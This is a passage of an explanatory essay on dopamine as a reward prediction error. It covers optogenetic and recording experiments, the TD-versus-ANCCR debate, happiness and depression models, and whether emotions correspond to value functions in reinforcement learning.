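where V_mixed combines the two estimates. Early in training, the stored values are near 0 while the inferred ones are already about right. With γ at 0.9 and equal weights, the errors over the last three steps to a reward of 1 are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45, which is a ramp. It should fade as the stored values catch up. Ramps do fade in mice that spend many sessions running between two familiar rewards, and they come back when the rewards change places. Inferred values would also explain why ramps can appear after only a few encounters with a new reward, long before a slow learner could have stored anything useful.

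Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found dopamine ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself. This pattern is not expected if dopamine reports either plain value or the standard TD error.

### Switching the neurons on and off

Recordings show only what dopamine activity resembles, so experimenters use light to stimulate or silence dopamine neurons and find out what they do. Starkweather and Uchida (2021) review the results in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*. Steinberg and colleagues put rats through Kamin's blocking procedure but stimulated their dopamine neurons when the food came. The rats learned about the cue that should have been blocked, as if the food had surprised them. Chang and colleagues taught rats that each of two cues meant three pellets, then gave them six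 pellets when the cues came together. Silencing dopamine neurons during the last three pellets made the rats respond less to one of the cues afterward, as if they had received less food than expected.

Stimulation could undo blocking by acting as a prediction error or by making food seem better, since a better reward also undoes blocking. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that separated the two explanations and supported prediction error.

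Those manipulations took place at the time of the reward. The dopamine response to a learned cue is harder to interpret because value and prediction error both rise when the cue appears. To separate the two, Maes and colleagues (2020) silenced dopamine neurons as the cue came on, using two procedures with the same 16 rats. The rats had already learned that a light, A, predicted food.

In the first procedure, a new sound came before A, and no food was given. Rats normally learn to respond to such a sound because it leads to something valuable. With dopamine silenced at the start of A, they learned much less about the new sound. Both accounts predict this, since removing A's value would also remove the error A produces.

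The second procedure was blocking, for which the accounts predict different results. Another new sound was presented together with A, and food followed. If the dopamine at A carries A's prediction of food, silencing it should make the food surprising again, and the rats should learn about the sound. If it carries only the error, A should still predict the food and block learning about the sound. The rats showed no more learning about this sound than about one they had heard without the silencing.

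The result favours the view that dopamine reports error rather than value, with some reservations. Starkweather and Uchida point out that a value signal might have rebounded once the light went off, in time to block learning. Also, no one recorded the neurons to see exactly what the light did to them.

### A circuit that subtracts

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for where the brain computes the error. They trained mice with an odour followed by a pulse of light that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. D1 neurons there came to respond more strongly to the odour but didn't respond to the dopamine itself, which is how a stored prediction should behave. D2 neurons showed no such change.

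The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice and found that each D1 signal produced a quick burst in dopamine neurons, followed by a delayed inhibition. The dopamine neurons were in effect adding the present signal and subtracting the one just before it, matching the terms γV(t+1) − V(t).

If a D1 signal jumps from 0 to 1, holds for a few time steps and drops back to 0, a discount factor γ of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 at the jump, −0.5 while the signal holds and −1 at the drop. With γ at 1, the error would be 0 while the signal holds. The recorded dopamine did fall below baseline during steady stimulation, and a formula with γ below 1 fitted better than a pure rate of change. The estimated discount factor was 0.53 per second, close to the average Masset and colleagues had found, though Sousa's recordings gave about 0.9.

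Campbell and colleagues also used a drug to silence this part of the striatum in mice that had learned to expect water. The mice's dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted water, but no more than usual to unpredicted water. That is good evidence that the region supplies the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract. On this account, D1 neurons carry something close to V and dopamine neurons carry δ.

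However, the artificial training had weak effects. The dopamine response to the trained odour was only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the neuroscientist Kauê Costa notes that the team measured facial movements, and that an effect on choices would strengthen the case. It also isn't obvious why stimulating D1 neurons first excites dopamine neurons, since D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact.

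Dopamine could still play a role in motivation. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* compares models with the results of several stimulation and silencing experiments, and concludes that the error at a cue and the cue's value both drive an animal's response directly. So Berke could be right about how dopamine affects behaviour even if dopamine encodes an error.

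### Looking forward or looking back

A TD learner starts from a cue and predicts the rewards that may follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), by Jeong, Taylor and colleagues on the team led by Namboodiri, proposes that animals instead start from the reward and look back for its cause.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times and food follows 10 times, but food never comes without the bell. Looking forward, the bell predicts food 10% of the time. Looking back, the bell came before the food every time. An animal surrounded by cues but short of rewards saves effort by searching its memory only when something important happens. It can still get a forward prediction from Bayes' rule:

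P(food after bell) = P(bell before food) × P(food) / P(bell).

If food arrives at 1% of moments and the bell rings at 10% of them, this gives 1 × 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%.

The team calls its model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In the model, dopamine signals that the present event is meaningful enough for the animal to look for its cause. Rewards are meaningful from the start, and a cue becomes meaningful once the animal learns that it leads to reward. In most ordinary tasks, including blocking, this signal looks much like a prediction error. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests for which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and the results matched ANCCR's predictions in all 11 tests.

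| Test | Prediction of standard TD models | Result in mice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated unexpected sugar | Response falls slightly | Response rose |
| 2. Longer wait since the last sugar | Smaller response | Larger response |
| 3. Learning that a cue brings sugar | Cue response and licking develop together | Cue response came well before licking |
| 4. Delay lengthened from 3 to 9 seconds | Cue response shrinks | No significant change |
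| 5. The old reward time, after that change | Dip at 3 seconds | No dip |
| 6. Sugar stops coming | Cue response disappears as licking does | Cue response outlasted licking |
| 7. Extra sugar without the cue | No change, if the model covers only the trial itself | Cue response fell quickly |
| 8. A second cue before the first one's sugar | Negative response | Weaker but positive response |
| 9. Response during early learning | Moves gradually back from sugar to cue | Grew at the cue without moving |
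| 10. Two cues in a row | Later cue gains its response first | Both rose together |
| 11. Dopamine silenced from the second cue to the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under TD learning, the error should be largest at the first drops. As the model learns that sugar is common here, the value of waiting rises, perhaps from 0 to 0.1, and the error at each drop falls from 1 to 0.9. It can't rise above 1, the error for a wholly unexpected drop. ANCCR compares the rate of reward, counting the drop that has just arrived, with the usual rate. Both are close to zero in an inexperienced mouse, so its signal starts low and grows toward the full worth of the sugar.

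Dopamine rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the rise is unlikely to have occurred because they needed time to learn that sugar was good.

Naoshige Uchida, who led the teleport study, replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that the 11 tests rule out only simple versions of TD learning, and that ANCCR has failures of its own. When Uchida's group ran the ANCCR code on the teleport task, its output didn't match the bursts in the mice. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a likely reward doesn't come than when an unlikely one doesn't.

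More elaborate TD models replace the fixed row of time steps with the animal's beliefs about where it is in the task. Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment in which water came between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after an odour, but only on 90% of trials. Once half of the rewards would normally have arrived, a mouse still waiting should put the chance of water at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. Once 90% would have arrived, the chance falls to 47%. Late water should therefore be the most surprising, and it did produce the largest dopamine response. When water came on every trial, the mice had no reason to doubt that it would come, and the pattern of responses was very different.

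Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used this approach against ANCCR. They gave mice rewards after a familiar cue, plus extra rewards that came either unannounced or after another cue. Either way, the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards, so learning by looking back from rewards should weaken its link to reward in both cases. But unannounced rewards weakened it more. A TD model can explain this if unannounced rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so that the cue signals less of an improvement. According to the commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the dopamine responses matched TD errors computed from the animals' beliefs.

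Namboodiri had already objected to this kind of defence in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, warning that the error theory "could literally fit everything" because a modeller is free to choose which situations the animal distinguishes. Jeong and colleagues had also conceded that some unknown choice might make TD fit their data. The objection is fair, but it applies to both sides, because *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* also relies on an assumption about how mice see the task. It answers Qian and colleagues by suggesting that mice treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, which would protect the original cue when another cue announces the extra rewards.

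*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* gives ANCCR's supporters a stronger argument. In its experiments, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so an hour of training has about the same effect. In ordinary TD models, learning depends on the number of experiences, so they predict that more pairings in the same hour will produce more learning. A modeller could adjust the learning rate to fit the results, but nothing in the TD equation makes that rate depend on the time between rewards.

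The two sides also disagree about what evidence would refute a theory. Uchida wants to test properties that all TD models share. By that standard, a teleport toward reward that produced no dopamine burst would have been strong evidence against them. Samuel Gershman, who has defended the error account of ramps, told The Transmitter that compelling enough evidence would make him drop the theory "on a dime", but that the present evidence falls short. Namboodiri wants a single version of the TD model that explains all the findings, instead of a different one for each experiment. ANCCR predicts that a cue keeps its link to reward when the rewards stop, so it would count against that model if the dopamine response to the cue vanished as soon as the animal stopped responding.

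Neither side has conceded. Namboodiri told Mesa in June 2026 that Campbell's circuit doesn't "totally rule out" ANCCR, because that model also involves a difference between present and previous values. In October 2026, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural treatment for autism, still listed ANCCR as an alternative.

### Reward only, or more

Many dopamine neurons respond to things other than reward. Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded VTA neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some responded to sights, and others to movement or the demands of the task. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the data, told The Transmitter, "I was just so blinded." He had expected an ordinary prediction error to explain these responses, but it didn't.

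Dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum respond to threats but not to rewards, and appear to help mice learn what to avoid. In work published in 2025, researchers also found action prediction errors there, which are the gaps between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. Learning from these errors strengthens whatever the animal does repeatedly, whether or not the result is good, so it could build habits without a value function.

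Some dopamine responses in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward errors is strongest, also don't fit the error account. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, loud noise lowered dopamine in rats, and so did a cue that predicted it. But dopamine fell by about the same amount whether the noise was unexpectedly loud or unexpectedly mild, and an error signal should have differed between the two. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new cues with no connection to reward raised dopamine in mice, and that the response faded with repetition. The TD error for these cues should be zero unless unfamiliar things start out with some value.

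Dopamine also responds to details that don't affect value. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar worth. In other work, silencing the neurons prevented rats from learning that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to connect the preceding cues with the particular events that followed, but didn't make the cues valuable in themselves.

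These results count against the idea that dopamine trains only a value function, but they don't rule out that it signals errors. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* found the classic pattern in rats when food pellets followed a cue, and concluded, as its title states, that the errors extend to other kinds of information.

Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues try to explain dopamine neurons' varied responses as reward prediction errors. No dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain, so, they argue, each computes its error from the few features that reach it. Suppose a mouse's value estimate is the sum of one part based on what it sees and another based on how it is moving. A landmark comes into view and raises the first part by 0.3, while a clumsy turn lowers the second by 0.1. A neuron with only visual input signals +0.3, and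 one with only movement input signals −0.1. Each signal looks like a response to sight or movement, but together they add up to the correct total error, +0.2. The neurons in this account differ in their inputs, and they can also differ in optimism, as Dabney and colleagues proposed.

Joshua Dudman, whose group studies how mice learn tasks from scratch, objects that the model reproduces the general shape of the data but not the measured sizes of the responses. He and Luke Coddington favour the view that dopamine instead sets how fast the animal learns, with large adjustments at first and smaller ones as performance improves. This would explain why trained animals still release some dopamine when they receive rewards they fully expect.

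Daw and Witten's model would be hard to defend if the neurons' signals did not add up to a reward prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa argue that a value-based error already cannot explain learning that occurs without any reward. The broader proposal that dopamine signals errors of every kind can accommodate those findings, but it is harder to refute because almost any surprising event involves an error about something.

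## Whether emotions are value functions

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, and asked what the counterpart of emotion is in machine learning. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever replied. But he doubted there was a great analogy, because value functions play little part in current AI training. A few minutes later he suggested more cautiously that the human value function may be "modulated by emotions" in a way that evolution has hard-coded.

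If emotions are the value function, the man had no estimate of future reward, whereas if they only modulate it, he had a badly tuned one. The story fits both explanations, and a brain injury can damage several abilities at once.

The case of the man who had trouble choosing socks after losing his emotions counts against one narrow version of the idea, in which emotions only help people learn. Sutskever described a value function mainly as a way to speed up training, and said that a learner could do all the same things without one, only more slowly. But a grown man has already learned to choose socks. If losing his emotions disrupted that choice, people must use emotions to make decisions as well as to learn.

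### Four things the claim could mean

An emotion could correspond to any of the main terms in the TD equation, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), or to something that changes them. Suppose a dog has bitten a child.

| Emotion as | Place in the theory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | r | The bite hurts, without any learning |
| Learned value | V | The child dreads the street where the dog lives |
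| Prediction error | δ | The child feels alarm when the dog appears, and relief when its owner puts it on a lead |
| An adjuster | Whatever changes r, V or the learning rates | The child becomes anxious, and bad experiences now count for more than good ones |

Emotions are literally value functions only if they are learned values rather than rewards. This matters because experience can correct a value. If a child's dread of a street is part of the value function V, enough harmless walks down the street will remove it. If the dread were part of the reward r, every walk would be bad in itself, and the child would have no mistaken prediction to unlearn.

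In the interview, Sutskever and Patel move between these meanings. Sutskever's example of a learner driver who can tell immediately how badly the drive is going sounds like learned value. Hunger, which he wasn't sure counts as an emotion, is closer to built-in reward. When he said that emotions make us tire of one reward and pursue another, he was describing an adjuster. Patel said he didn't know whether "value function" or "reward function" was the better name for our evolved drives.

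### Cards and happiness

Schultz and colleagues hinted at a link to human feeling in their 1997 paper. They wrote that their model matched people's choices in simple card games, and cited work by Antonio Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their co-workers. In that work, people chose between decks of cards, some of which lost money in the long run. As they played, they developed a skin response, a slight change in sweating, that predicted whether a deck was good or bad.

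A skin response that comes before the outcome looks like learned value. It could also be a prediction error, because value changes when a player begins to consider a different deck. Schultz and colleagues mention the skin response only as an interesting parallel, and it is not direct evidence about dopamine.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested the link between reward and feeling more directly. They asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose 150 times between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The model that best explained their ratings was

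Happiness(t) = w₀ + Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ [w₁ × certain reward(j) + w₂ × expected value(j) + w₃ × prediction error(j)],

where the sum runs over every trial j so far. The forgetting factor λ makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of one just received. The model explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but they ended no happier than they began.

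All three weights were positive, and the weight on the error was larger than the weight on expected value. Suppose they are 8 and 4 points per pound. Ignoring forgetting, a gamble then changes happiness by

4 × expected value + 8 × (reward − expected value) = 8 × reward − 4 × expected value.

Someone who gets £0 when they could have won £2 had an expected value of £1, so they lose 4 points, while someone who gets £0 when they could have lost £2 gains 4. A high expectation raises happiness while the person waits, but its overall effect is negative once the outcome is known.

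Two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, gave similar results. In one, half of the gambles ended without revealing the outcome. Gambles with a higher expected value still made people happier, which shows that expectation matters on its own. A phone game with 18,420 players produced the same pattern, and FORRT's entry on the study lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed it.

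So momentary happiness depends on both value and error. It also reflects past events, whereas a value function estimates future reward. Recent surprises could help predict future rewards if good and bad luck came in runs, but in this task one gamble's outcome did not help predict the next.

Later studies complicate the formula. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of rewards separately from their probability. Happiness followed only the errors people needed for learning, which were errors about probability rather than size. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, showed people what they had won and what the other option would have paid. The pleasantness of their feelings depended on the reward, the prediction error and the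 comparison with the option they had turned down. The standard TD error has no term for that comparison, which resembles regret.

The evidence that dopamine produces these changes in happiness is weaker. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the lower striatum correlated with the happiness people reported later, but a formal test did not show that this activity mediated the effect of events on happiness. Just before people rated their happiness, the ratings correlated with activity in the right anterior insula, a region linked to awareness of the body, not the striatum. A drug that raises dopamine doesn't lift healthy people's mood by itself, but according to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, a later experiment found that boosting dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Dopamine may therefore influence how strongly people react to events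 more than how happy they are overall.

### Depression as a loss of optimistic neurons

If low expected value lowers mood, a fault in the neurons that train the value function could cause depression. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose such a theory in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025). They start from experiments in which long-lasting mild stress silenced some dopamine neurons in rodents' VTA, while the others fired much as before.

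Fewer active neurons should mean weaker bursts and pauses, so depressed people should learn less from both good and bad outcomes. Many studies instead find that they learn less than other people from good outcomes but about as much or more from bad ones. Botvinick and colleagues therefore propose that the inactive neurons are mainly the optimistic ones.

In the earlier three-channel example, an even chance of 1 or nothing had values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Without the optimistic channel, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.35. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 is still worth 0.5 in both remaining channels, so the learner now prefers it to the gamble. Simulations by Botvinick and colleagues also produced this aversion to risk, along with smaller errors after good outcomes and faster learning from losses than from gains.

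In this theory, V changes but the reward itself, r, does not. Consistent with this, researchers have surprisingly little evidence that depressed people get less pleasure from immediate rewards such as sweet tastes. Botvinick and colleagues rely on the happiness model to explain how low values lead to low mood.

But in that model, low expectations also make outcomes more pleasant. With the weights used above, a learner who values the gamble at 0.5 gets an average of 2 points from expectation and nothing from errors, which cancel out. A pessimist who values it at 0.35 gets 1.4 points from expectation, but the outcomes exceed the prediction by 0.15 on average, which adds 1.2 points and makes the pessimist happier, with a total of 2.6. The theory can avoid this result if mood depends on errors after each channel has weighted them, because the weighted errors average zero in every channel. Rutledge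 and colleagues used a single unweighted error, so their results don't show whether mood depends on the weighted errors.

Botvinick and colleagues call the selective loss of optimistic neurons the most speculative part of the theory. To test it, researchers could measure dopamine neurons in stressed rodents, where neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should be scarce. Silencing D1 neurons in the striatum for a long time should also produce depression-like symptoms, while silencing D2 neurons should not.

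The theory faces difficulties even if those tests succeed. Some other forms of stress have different effects on dopamine neurons, and not every study finds that depressed people avoid risk or learn poorly from good outcomes. The theory also doesn't directly explain why depressed people make gloomy predictions about specific events. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that low mood may bias memory and judgment, which would make emotion an adjuster as well as a value.

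### From error to feeling

Dopamine's best-supported role is to signal the prediction error, δ, so dopamine is not itself a value function. But an error requires a prediction, so evidence for δ is indirect evidence for a value function, V. Campbell's experiments point to D1 neurons in the striatum as a place where mice store V. This is a good reason to think that brains have value functions. Whether activity in these D1 neurons feels like anything to a mouse is a separate question.

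The theory also doesn't explain what makes an outcome good. Schultz and colleagues noted that an object's value to an animal can change with the animal's internal state, but their model takes that value as an input.

One reply is to derive reward from the body's needs, an approach called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and each drink supplies two. The first drink brings it two units closer to the right level, so the reward is 2. The second takes it from one unit short to one unit over, which is no closer, so the reward is 0. This works well for thirst but is harder to apply to friendship or fairness. Sutskever called it mysterious that evolution made people care about their social standing, because the body has no sensor for it.

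Feelings may themselves be part of the reward, r. Parr and colleagues found that people preferred options that had led to better feelings, even when the analysis controlled for how much money those options had paid. If feelings are part of r, at least some emotions help to train the value function.

Experiments on unfair offers support the same conclusion. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025), in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, found that errors in predicting money and errors in predicting feelings corresponded to partly separate signals in the brain's electrical activity. The same laboratory had already separated the two kinds of error in people's choices, in four experiments published in 2021 with 1,016 participants. In most of these, a stranger proposed how to split a sum of money, such as keeping 80 cents and giving the participant 20. The participant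 could accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Participants predicted the offer and how it would make them feel, then reported how they felt when they received it.

In the first experiment, an offer that felt worse than expected predicted rejection more strongly than an offer that was smaller than expected. In another, people with signs of depression relied less than others on errors in predicting feelings, but just as much on errors in predicting money.

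These results show that money and emotion are different, but they don't show that emotion lies outside reinforcement learning. For a person who dislikes unfairness, an unfair offer is a bad outcome whatever the sum. It is also unclear whether the surprise affects choices. Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues point out in *Emotion and prediction errors* that how an offer feels may already include the surprise. When Heffner and colleagues put both the feeling and the error in predicting it into the same model, only the feeling predicted choices.

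Some evidence suggests that emotion can also adjust the learning signal. Brown (2026), in *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, had 56 people choose among three options paired with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The pictures changed how closely brain activity followed prediction errors but had little effect on what people chose.

### One number and many feelings

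In the 1997 model, dopamine broadcasts a single number. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other brain systems to supply the details through signals with many components.

A single value also can't distinguish fear from anger. An oncoming car and an insult might both have a value of −5, but a person should jump away from the car and perhaps argue with whoever insulted them. Distributional coding could replace −5 with several values, such as −7, −5 and −3. These would show how uncertain the outcome is, but they still wouldn't distinguish the car from the insult.

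A learner could avoid this problem by storing a separate value for each need or each action. With the car, jumping away might be worth −1 and arguing −9, while with the insult, arguing might have the higher value. The separate dopamine signals for threats make some such division plausible. But fear and anger involve more than a list of action values. Vollberg and colleagues note that theories of emotion describe several components, including a judgment about the situation, a facial expression, an urge to act and changes in the body. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* accepts the comparison with value functions but objects that emotions carry more information than a single number. A value function matches valence, how good or bad a feeling is, better than it matches a whole emotion.

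### Wanting and liking

Even valence may not depend on dopamine. Schultz has noted that feelings are hard to study in animals, which can't report them. The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues use facial reactions to tastes instead. These reactions, which they call "liking", change with drugs that act on the brain's opioid system but hardly at all with changes in dopamine. Dopamine matters for "wanting", the power of a reward to attract an animal and make it act. In addiction, people can intensely want a drug that they no longer much like.

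*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that liking and wanting normally go together, as two aspects of the same reward system, but its example separates emotion from expected value. If a person has an even chance of receiving fruit juice worth 1, the motivational state beforehand has a value of 0.5, while the emotional state after the juice arrives has a value of 1.

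Peter Dayan, who helped to write both the 1997 paper and the happiness study, has proposed a way to connect liking with value. What matters to an animal's survival is the nutrition in its food, but digestion is slow. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that taste provides an early guess. Written φ, the guess enters the error as a difference:

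δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now).

Suppose an animal that has learned nothing yet, with V at 0 everywhere, eats something sweet. φ rises from 0 to 1, which produces an error of +1 long before digestion. If the food is nutritious, r is 1 when the nutrients arrive and φ falls back to 0, so the error is 0 and the early credit remains. If the food was only sweetener, r is 0 and the error is −1, which cancels the early credit. After many meals of sweetener, V settles at −1 while the animal waits for nutrients that never come, and V + φ is 0, so the animal can still like the taste after learning that the food is worthless.

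Experiments that separate taste from digestion fit this account. An animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. How much it then drinks depends largely on what reaches its gut, which signals the dopamine system through the vagus nerve.

Dayan's φ is an estimate of future reward, so in this case a feeling does correspond to something like a value function. But the estimate is built in, and V corrects for its mistakes. The feeling comes from the change in φ. That change contributes to the dopamine prediction error but doesn't depend on dopamine.
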